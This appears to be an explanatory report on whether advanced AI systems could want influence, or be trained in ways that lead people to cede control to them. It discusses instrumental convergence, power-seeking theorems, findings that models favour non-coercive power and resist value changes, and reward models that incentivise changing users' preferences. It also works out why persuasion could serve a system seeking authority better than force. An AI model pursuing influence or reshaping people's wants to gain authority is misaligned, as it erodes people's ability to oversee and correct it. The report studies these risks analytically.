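# Could Advanced AI Systems Develop Desires That Lead Humans to Cede Control to Them?

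## The question and the argument behind it

People could lose control over artificial intelligence (AI) because they have come to want to hand it over, even if no machine seizes it. In a hypothetical country, ministries have planned the national budget on one AI system's advice for fifteen years, and the advice has been good. The government then holds a referendum on whether to let the system set the budget itself, with no later parliament or referendum able to take the authority back. Turnout is high, nobody tampers with the count, and 83% vote yes. Ten years later, most of them are still pleased with the result.

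An AI system can come to hold authority of this kind by three routes. The first is AI takeover, in which the system takes authority by force or fraud, and the referendum is a formality or never happens. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks what people would lose by this. The second is that people give the authority away for reasons unrelated to the system's goals, for example because their ministers are corrupt or because a neighbouring country has automated its budget and grown richer. A slow version of this across a whole civilisation is called gradual disempowerment, which *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* credits to Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The third, which is the subject of this report, is that people give the authority away because the system's goals, or the training that produced those goals, changed what they wanted. After fifteen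 years of the system's advice, for example, they might think less of their own judgement and care more about calm administration than about having a say.

Whether the system's goals led people to cede control depends on whether these voters would still have said yes if the system had had other goals or been trained differently. If they would have, its goals did not cause the surrender. The ballots would look the same either way, and real cases would probably mix the two, with tired voters who had their own reasons for wanting relief and a system that gave them more.

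The worry is much older than computers. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) described a country that had destroyed its machines after a scholar argued that they were evolving and that the people who tended them would end up as their servants. Its preface traces the book to "Darwin among the Machines", an article published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) came closer to the present question, although its plot does not depend on the Machine wanting anything. Forster's characters live underground in single rooms, where a global Machine meets every need. Vashti, a contented lecturer, kisses its instruction book and feels "the delirium of acquiescence", and her son has to remind her that men made the Machine. The air-ships have many skylights because they were built when people still wanted to look at the world directly, but Vashti's generation wants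 the blinds down. People see the danger too late, when the Machine fails.

### Control, delegation and ceding control

In much of the debate, "loss of control" means losing control of the AI, so that nobody can constrain it or switch it off. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from what people want to be able to do. They define people as in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but whose outcome is not settled in advance, and can then reach those goals reliably. This has four requirements: the ability to set goals and change them later, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings produce, and a good enough fit between one's own goals and those of any subordinate people or systems. If any of these fails, people lose some control.

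Chin and colleagues included the condition about outcomes settled in advance to exclude cases such as the sunrise. A person who wants the sun to come up tomorrow will get what he wants, but he doesn't control whether it does. The condition also applies to the referendum. The voters go on getting budgets they like, but they would get those budgets whatever they did, and if they came to dislike them, they could not set a new goal and reach it. The system may consult them, but whether it listens depends on its own goals.

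Control here means people's ability to decide an outcome and to reverse the decision later. Delegation means letting a system decide while keeping a practical ability to take the decision back. Ceding control means handing decisions over, by agreement or by habit, to the point where people can no longer take them back in practice.

People can delegate without losing any control that matters, and delegating often gives them more. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which securing a higher-level goal requires giving up control at a lower level. A manager who wants a hard problem solved, for example, has to let the specialists choose their methods. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether someone is in control without specifying what they control and at which level. A parcel company controls whether parcels are delivered, even though its drivers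 steer the trucks.

Three familiar arrangements show how the definitions apply. The first, using a satellite navigator, is delegation. The navigator picks the turns and the driver picks the destination. It can even widen the driver's control by detecting a closed road and suggesting a way round. Someone who has used one for years may no longer be able to find the way unaided. That loss is real, but it is small and low-level, and a paper map would make up for most of it.

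Using an autopilot is also delegation, since the pilot can disengage it at the press of a button. But taking a decision back in practice requires more than a button. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, back in control, flew the aircraft into a stall and never recovered it. Chin and colleagues cite the crash as a failure of sensing, but it also shows that people can have full formal control over a machine's task and be unable, at that moment, to use it well.

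The central bank is the hardest of the three cases. The British Parliament gave the Bank of England power over interest rates, but the Treasury still sets the inflation target and Parliament could repeal the law. The European Central Bank is much harder to overrule, because every member state would have to agree to change the treaty that guarantees its independence. Governments made reversal difficult on purpose, because a promise of low inflation isn't credible if the next finance minister can drop it. Even so, the bank's governors serve fixed terms, governments choose their successors, and the treaty has an amendment procedure, so governments can still take back control, though slowly. The referendum country has gone further, since it kept no procedure for reversing its decision.

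Humans could also cede control without holding a referendum or deciding to make the arrangement permanent. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system to pursue one goal and later wants a different goal, but keeps the old one because replacing the system would cost too much.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss when people cede control. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the shape of civilisation. In the referendum country, nobody is incapacitated, since daily life goes on much as before, but people are clearly disenfranchised, at least within the one domain that the voters gave up.

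Domination is harder to judge. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. The coach has power over the team without dominating it, and the voters consented just as the players did. But players can leave a team, and nothing in the example suggests that the coach spent fifteen years producing their consent. In a footnote, Bales considers AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people prefer and believe. He thinks this raises similar issues but does not count it as disenfranchisement. His scheme would therefore count the vote as disenfranchisement, but not the years of shaping that led to it.

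### Training by reward and by human ratings

The way developers build an AI system could give it goals that nobody chose. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. They first adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of writing. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model has the habits that scored well.

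For some tasks a program can work out the reward, for instance by checking whether a piece of code runs. No program can check whether advice was wise or a reply was tactful, so developers turn to human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

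P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Developers fit the scores to raters' actual choices. They then use the score as the reward for the first model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They can also add signals from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

A trained model does not necessarily aim at its reward. Training strengthens whatever internal processes produced high scores, and these may give the model a different aim or no aim at all. The reward also reflects a rater's approval but not the reason for it. An answer that satisfies a desire the rater already had can score the same as one that creates a new desire and then satisfies it.

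### The argument in five premises

The worry about an induced handover is really a chain of claims, and it helps to have them apart:

1. AI systems can have desires in the functional sense, and these could include a desire for influence over people.
2. Training can reward a system for changing what people want, or for deepening their reliance on it.
3. AI systems are able to bring such changes about.
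4. People who had changed in these ways would cede control.
5. This would be a loss even though they agreed to it.

A desire, in the functional sense, is an internal state that steers a system towards an outcome across varied circumstances, whether or not the system feels anything. Chin and colleagues use the word in much this way when they accept that a corporation wants to maximise shareholder value, and they extend it to any AI system whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. The first premise therefore does not depend on machine consciousness. It does require that something in the system steers towards influence, which flattering text alone does not show.

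The second and third premises are separate because either could hold alone. Training might reward a change in people that no system is skilled enough to cause, or a system might have the skill but no training that favours using it. Reliance here means the share of a person's decisions that follow the system's advice without independent judgement, so it can rise without any change in what the person wants.

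The fourth premise is the largest step in the argument. A person may ask a chatbot what to cook every evening for years and still object to letting it govern, and a large shift in opinion on a policy is far short of a vote to make a machine's authority permanent. Bales writes that the case for radical disempowerment rests on several claims, including that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. He does not try to establish that claim, and he considers the existing arguments for these claims as a whole speculative.

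No experiment could settle the fifth premise, since it is a claim about value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which aims to measure disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, takes a firm position on it. The paper treats values as something each person has to discover, so an assistant that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that user, even if its intentions are good. In one of its examples, a user comes under unconscious pressure to rank economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse, and the paper treats both cases the same way. Someone who thinks that a life goes well when people get what they want will reply that the contented voters lost nothing. The answer then depends largely on whether the influence was manipulation, and philosophers disagree about how to define that word.

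### A strong and a weak reading

On the strong reading of the question, the system aims to be given control. It has an internal state that represents people giving it authority, and it chooses its advice partly because that advice makes this more likely. It might pursue authority as an instrumental goal, because authority would help it achieve its other goals. On the weak reading, the system has no such aim, and selection by reward is enough to produce advice that leads people to cede control.

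The budget adviser illustrates the weak reading. Suppose its developers update it every month using the ministers' ratings. One variant lays out several options and leaves the minister to choose, which the minister finds tiring. Another recommends a single option and adds that the matter is rather technical. Ministers rate the second variant higher, so the update favours it. After fifteen years and 180 updates, the adviser has a settled habit of making people's choices for them and the ministers are out of practice at choosing, though nobody planned either result.

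The two kinds of system could behave identically for a long time. They should start to behave differently when something prevents their usual behavior. If a new law required the adviser to present several options, a system that aimed at authority would look for another way to get it, perhaps by making the list too long to use. A system with only habits would keep its remaining habits until the ratings selected new ones.

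*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives a small example of how people can lose power without any system aiming at it. In its simulations, an assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the same space. When the assistant could intervene directly, how often it disempowered the bystander as a side effect depended heavily on the objective its designers chose. A version that inferred the user's goal and served it did so in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% for a version that tried to maximise empowerment. The result supports only that narrow point, because the simulated bystander never agreed to anything or came to want anything new.

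The weak reading claims less because it does not need the first premise. As an illustration, someone who gave each of the first four premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together about a 24% chance. Without the first premise, that rises to about 34%. But the fourth premise is a problem for the weak reading. Monthly ratings can keep favouring reliance without favouring an irrevocable grant of authority, which would happen at most once and which no monthly rating measures. The process might therefore stall when people depend heavily on the system but can still reverse that dependence. A system that aimed at the handover would have a reason to continue past that point.

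The two readings also call for different remedies. Under the strong reading, developers would have to find out what a system aims at, by examining its inner workings or testing it in situations where an aim would show. Under the weak reading, they would have to change which behavior is rewarded, because the problem could remain even if an inspection found no aim of gaining influence.

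## Whether an AI system could want influence over people

The strong reading of the question requires a system that wants people to give it authority. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. On some theories, a great many machines have desires, and on others none do, so the argument's first premise can seem trivially true or impossible to defend, depending on which theory the reader accepts.

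### Theories of desire, applied to machines

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a simple form of it, in which an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Philosophers therefore usually add belief, so that Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one, such as going to the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend. She can want a mango without doing any of these things, for example if she is asleep or wants something else more.

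Interpretationists, of whom Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly when the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024). Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald apply the interpretationist view to language models that use new names to refer to new things. They find this behaviour easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the models than by going through the details of the computation, and they count this as some evidence that the models have them.

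Two smaller groups of theories explain desire in terms of learning or pleasure. Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On pleasure-based theories, to want something is to be disposed to enjoy it when you seem to have it and to dislike it when you seem to lack it. Galen Strawson, who defends a theory of this kind, holds that nothing can be a desire *for* anything without consciousness.

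A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a problem for the generous theories. It switches the heating on whenever the room is cold, so the simple action theory gives it a desire for a warm room. The amended theory hardly does, because the thermostat can do only one thing, and it goes on closing the same switch even if somebody unplugs the heater. Interpretationists face a similar objection about thermometers. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports Dennett's reply that a thing counts as a believer only if treating it as one explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. For anyone who knows how a thermostat works, a desire for a warmer room explains nothing further. A thermostat doesn't learn, and nobody supposes that it feels, so the other two theories give it no desires either.

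Suppose a recommender system chooses each viewer's next video by predicting how long they will watch, and adjusts its predictions every night based on what people watched. This description of its design already predicts most of its behaviour, so an interpretationist has little reason to credit it with desires. But learning driven by a signal about watching is close to what Schroeder thinks desire is, so on his theory the recommender may be a better candidate than a chatbot whose developers have finished training it. Most people would expect the reverse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates learning-based theories the least plausible at first sight, because they could attribute desires to a creature unable to move or feel.

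Suppose a chatbot plays a pirate captain for half an hour. The assumption that it wants treasure predicts its replies well until the user asks for a lentil recipe and it drops the role. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the worry that a language model's behaviour might be too disorganised for the model to have desires at all. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids part of this problem by attributing "quasi-desires" to "quasi-agents", each tied to the memory of one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-desire is whatever an interpretationist would call a desire, without the claim that it is a real one. On this account, the captain quasi-wants treasure for as long as the conversation lasts. A wish for influence that lasted only one conversation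 could not sustain a fifteen-year effort to influence a finance ministry. That would require a memory that carried over between conversations, or a tendency that training had put into every conversation.

An agent that pursues a task for hours is the clearest case of the four. If the connection fails while an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, it might try a second route, then split up the files, then write to the administrator. These actions have only the goal in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a real, much smaller example from Smallville, a simulated village of software characters built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Each character combined a language model with a written memory and a daily planning routine. One character, whose description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what activities they would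 like and worked their answers into the plan. Some philosophers also require a desire to exist as an inner representation that causes behaviour, and the party planner meets even that requirement, because its goal was an English sentence in a file. The example shows that a goal can steer a system of this kind, but because the designers wrote the goal, it doesn't show that a system would acquire one nobody gave it.

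The first premise requires only the action theory with belief added, which covers any system that looks for another way to gain influence when someone blocks the first. An interpretationist would normally say that such a system has desires too. The premise doesn't require consciousness, because two advisers that sought authority with equal persistence would give the same advice even if only one of them felt any longing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of desire don't require consciousness, and that people who met intelligent aliens could plausibly know that the aliens had desires before knowing whether the aliens had experiences. Someone who thinks that desire requires feeling can read "quasi-desire" throughout without weakening the argument. Feeling matters to the separate question of whether people could wrong the system.

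The philosopher Chris Heathwood draws a different distinction that is relevant to the premise, between being merely disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent would be attracted to an action only if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its goals, and they count rote habit as a mere disposition. The budget adviser of the weak reading has only such a habit. The adviser would satisfy the simple action theory, but so does the woman with the stutter, so satisfying that theory does not establish genuine attraction.

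### Intention, reward and learned goal

If a system does come to want something, its developers may not have intended it, because what developers intend, what training rewards and what the trained system pursues can all differ. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a simple game, intending it to use keys to open chests. When keys are scarce, an agent that collects every key it can find will also open about as many chests as possible, so collecting keys earns nearly the same reward as trying to open chests. In surroundings with plenty of keys, the agent kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

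In that case, the reward matched the intended goal, but the agent learned a different one. In other cases, the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad also mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

The budget adviser might have learned to pursue sound budgets, high ratings, short meetings or ministers who do what it recommends. The same advice could achieve all four for years.

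Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow serious in language models, which understand what people want far better than a key-collecting program does. He put a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, asking whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew the relevant moral norms, but weaker evidence about what would steer it in a long task, because a system can know what its makers want and still pursue something else. Thorstad is probably right that a system trained on most of human writing won't confuse keys with chests. The difference between a minister who is well served and one who is content to follow is harder to see, and ratings might never reveal it.

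### Evidence that language models have stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough to count as values. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They required 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to choose between two descriptions at a time by answering "A" or "B". Because a model's choice can depend on which option comes first, they presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

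They then fitted scores to the choices, much as developers fit a reward model to raters' picks. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility wobbles from one answer to the next. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If x leads by one point and the two variances add up to one, the formula gives 84%. When one set of scores predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices hang together.

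Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. Models sometimes preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, a cycle that no set of fixed scores can explain. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to following expected-utility theory when judging gambles, valuing a 50% chance of something at about half as much as the thing itself.

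A consistent ranking is still not a desire, since a judge can rank dogs at a show without wanting any of them. Two of the tests come closer to measuring desire. In one, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and checked whether it named the option to which it had given the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The other test used 20 scenarios in which a starting situation led to a good or a bad ending with stated odds, for example a 70% chance of the good ending from one start and 20% from the other. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting situations more closely fitted the pattern expected if they valued those situations as means to the endings. When the researchers used unrealistic odds, the pattern disappeared.

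The finding closest to the first premise comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who scored the outcomes by how much personal power each would give an AI. They separated coercive power, which requires physical force, from non-coercive power. With some exceptions, larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. They moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this preference did not change with model size. A system with these preferences would somewhat like to be given authority, though it would dislike seizing it.

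A correlation between scores is limited evidence for that, and researchers dispute how stable such preferences are. The models had to choose between A and B, so they couldn't say that they didn't care. Averaging over both orders makes an answer that depends only on position look like indifference, so the averaged ranking can be steadier than any single reply. Even in the largest models, up to four in ten free choices went to something other than the top-scored option. The preferences also come from short questions about imaginary states of the world. The experiment didn't give any model several days, a budget and an opportunity to gain influence, so it can't settle whether the leaning towards non-coercive power would guide a model's actions. The paper reports a broadly similar gap between GPT-4o's choices and what it may say about them. Its pairwise choices implied that it would trade about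 ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

This evidence suggests that language models have something more orderly than random bias, and that the order increases with capability. The first premise's claim about functional desires is fairly well supported, especially for agents working on long tasks. Only one suggestive correlation supports its claim about influence, so most people who believe that claim rely on a more general argument.

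### The instrumental argument

A system might want influence over people because influence would help it get whatever else it wants. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in 2012. Tarsney (2025) gives a careful account of it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

The argument starts with a system that has final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and that chooses effective means to them. The next premise is that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals. The standard example is staying in operation, for which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) borrows Russell's phrase "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping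 present goals is useful because a system that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if somebody changes it to want staples instead. The conclusion, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent systems are likely to pursue these means, whatever their final goals.

An AI system with goals would have reason to want influence over people, because people own its computers, pay for its electricity, and can retrain it or switch it off. A system that can only give advice also gets things done only through people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) therefore treats cultivating reliance as an adviser's equivalent of acquiring resources.

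Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe also has to show that many intelligent systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Few people who want a pay rise also want to rule the world, so showing that these systems would seek some power isn't enough.

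The objection is strong against scenarios in which a machine overpowers people, but weaker against those in which it leads them to hand over control, because scruples against seizing power might not stop a system from seeking influence by accepted means. An AI adviser could care about human welfare, refuse to lie or threaten, and still want ministers to follow its advice because it expects better budgets to result. It would only have to undervalue people's ability to overrule it, which is a much smaller fault than being willing to enslave them. Thorstad's own example of slight misalignment is a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. Caring a little too much about people taking advice would matter more, because people who take advice more readily are also less likely to correct the adviser.

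### A theorem about keeping options open

The informal argument leaves much to judgement, so several researchers have tried to prove a version of it. The best-known attempt is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). An example with four outcomes illustrates its main idea.

Suppose a system has to choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, in which the system shuts down permanently. The second lets it pick any of three other outcomes. Nobody knows what the system values, so assume that each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so a system that picks the best outcome chooses the second door with a probability of 75%. If the second door led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99%.

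The result doesn't depend on the exact distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the largest reward is behind the second door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that moves through many states over time and discounts later rewards. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many assignments of the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. They define power as the average value of the best future the agent can reach, excluding the reward of its current state. If each reward in the example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the single outcome is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three is worth 0.75, so the second door gives more power.

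Shutdown offers only one future, so most random goals favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues go on to conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that this doesn't follow, since a system that values its options might use them to save whales. He also doubts the argument from counting futures. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the system does things like count sheep. In the example, suppose the first door leads to nine slightly different sheep-counting states instead of one shutdown. The best of the twelve outcomes would then lie behind the first door 75% of the time, the same figure as before but now in favour of that door. Either designers can make most systems safe by adding harmless states, or a sensible system would value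 all nine states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

The most damaging objection is that nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad makes this objection using the example of an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four acts, so by the theorem's arithmetic, most possible versions of him would prefer a crime. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn what matters made those arrangements very unlikely. Developers also have reasons for the training data they select and the behaviour they reward, so a trained system's goals will have some relation to what the developers were trying to produce.

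J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are randomly selected. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises him as finding that such desires only bias a system towards certain choices, without guaranteeing them. Thorstad reports Gallow's further point that disempowering humans might *reduce* a system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns against defining power as the ability to get what one wants without cost. Power in that sense is useful to everyone by definition, so the claim that everyone has a reason to seek it has no predictive value.

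Tarsney tries to work out how much of the case for power-seeking still holds. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the various outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, a system with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position also lets the system get a little more of whatever it might want, the system is almost certain to choose it. These results assume much less about the environment than Turner's, but they apply to few real choices, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. For those mixed cases, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the system's choice.

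His proof compares two options for influencing which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets the system rule out one outcome, and one of the other three is then chosen at random. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. A system that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. On average, it scores 1 with the first option, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 5/6 with the second. A system that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it averages 1/3 with the first option and 1/2 with the second. The two systems prefer different options, so no ranking of the options by power would predict both choices. An easily pleased budget adviser, for example, might want only a veto over disastrous budgets.

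Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. A system with almost any goal would have reason to seek a position from which it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless it were already achieving its goal very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. He expects the argument to be much less predictive when many strong parties hold one another in check, as he thinks they do in the present world. He also says he has given no reason to think that real systems' goals are anything like random.

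One reply is to drop the assumption of random goals. *The Veto Variable* treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goals are. It derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. It concedes that it can't predict what a system will do without knowing how strong the incentive is. A system's reason to reduce human oversight might be very weak. Oberman likewise calls the assumed distribution over rewards the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and defines power without it.

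Another reply is that training does shape goals, but may shape them towards seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power-seeking often leads to useful results, which raters reward. If raters punish power-seeking whenever they notice it, training may favour seeking power discreetly or where nobody is looking. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that the theorem gives no reason to expect AI systems to want influence, but not that training makes this unlikely, since a long history of reward can produce ambition in people as well as goodness.

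Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Utilities drawn at random would not converge in this way, so any leanings that come from training are likely to appear in many systems at once. Larger models were also less favourable towards futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which fits the item on Bostrom's list about keeping one's present goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Without the theorem, the case for expecting AI systems to want influence depends on such details of how developers train them, and the evidence on those details is thin and mixed.

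### When consent would serve a system better than force or obedience

A system that wanted influence would still have to choose how to get it, and persuasion could be a better choice than force even if it were less likely to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system values lasting authority at 100, continuing as an obedient adviser at 40 and being shut down at 0. If it tries force, it has a 50% chance of success and is shut down if it fails, so the expected value is 50. If it tries to win people's consent, it has a 30% chance of success, a 65% chance that people refuse but keep it as an adviser, and a 5% chance that they notice what it is doing and shut it down. The expected value is then 30 + 26 = 56, which is higher because a failed attempt at persuasion usually leaves the system in place as an adviser.

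Force would be the better choice if its chance of success rose above 56%, so seeking consent suits a system that can influence people but could not reliably defeat them. If obedience already gave the system most of what it wanted, it would have little reason to try either. With the same odds, obedience is the best choice once its value passes about 86. A system whose only goal was to carry out people's wishes as they stood would be in that position. One whose goal was people's approval might not be, since it could gain by changing what they approve of.

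A system might also prefer consent to force for reasons outside that calculation. Persuasion requires only an audience, without the machines or accomplices that force needs, though its chance of success depends on how persuasive the system is. People who have agreed to an arrangement also keep running the power stations and repairing the computers. Gallow's point about lost options doesn't apply, because those people are still there and still cooperative. A dislike of coercion, like the one Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models' choices, would rule out force but not persuasion. Tarsney allows that a system might be averse to power-seeking itself, which would be a better protection if developers could instil it. But that aversion would have to extend to authority that people offer freely, and a system trained to be helpful might treat accepting such an offer as part of its job.

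Tarsney illustrates power without conflict with a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in his sense, without having taken it from the others, but only as long as the others stay deferential. An AI system that held authority on the same terms would lose it as soon as people changed their minds. If it aimed to keep that authority, it would have a reason either to keep people deferential or to ask, while they still were, for a vote that no later parliament could undo.

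## How training can reward changing what people want

Training can make a system encourage people to defer to it even if the system wants nothing. Suppose ministers rate each of the budget adviser's reports out of ten, and the ratings serve as its reward. A minister's rating depends on the report and on what he wants from a report, which depends partly on the reports he has already read. After a year of reports that each make a single recommendation, he may find a list of options irritating. The ratings can rise because the reports have improved or because the ministers have become easier to please. The training algorithm receives only the ratings, so it reinforces the behavior that raised them in either case.

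*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes Stuart Russell's version of this argument, from a 2019 talk about social media feeds. Russell describes reinforcement learning as changing the state of the world to get more reward. For a feed rewarded for clicks, the relevant part of the world is the user's brain. The feed "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", and then it can send you whatever it predicts you will click on. This can work without making users happier. They might become more predictable by becoming more emotional, for example.

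### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Carey and colleagues turned the argument into a test that designers can run before they build the system. The designer draws a diagram of the system's decision, the things it might affect and the score, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly influences. The system can have what Carey and colleagues call a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score.

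Their running example is a lecturer who wants good test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but putting a lecture online doesn't make anyone ill, so the decision creates no incentive to control illness. A feed's choice of posts influences users' opinions, which influence their clicks, so the feed can have an incentive to control what its users think.

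The exact definition compares two expected scores for an optimal policy, meaning one that scores as well as any policy can. The first is the policy's expected score in some situation that could arise. The second is its expected score in the same situation if the user's opinions were those that a different choice of posts would have produced and everything else stayed the same. The feed has a control incentive on opinion if, for every optimal policy, the two scores differ in at least one situation.

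The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. Posts might affect opinions too weakly to matter, and a feed that can't find the best policy might never act on the incentive.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let that function change as the person changes. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts:

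- the possible states of the outside world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how they judge the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the system, a
- a rule that gives the odds of each next s and θ, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores any action as a person in that state would score it

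Because of the last part, a person in one state can judge what the system does to them in another. Similarly, a sober person can have firm views about what a barman should serve them when they are drunk.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. Under his original preferences, showing him the content scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Under his changed preferences, showing him the content scores 100 and leaving him alone scores −100.

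Now suppose the system adds up Bob's reactions as he has them. It then maximises

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ_(H−1)(a_(H−1))

where θ_t is Bob's cognitive state at step t, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. Over two steps, changing Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to change Bob at once and keep him changed. By his original wants, those ten steps would score −1,000.

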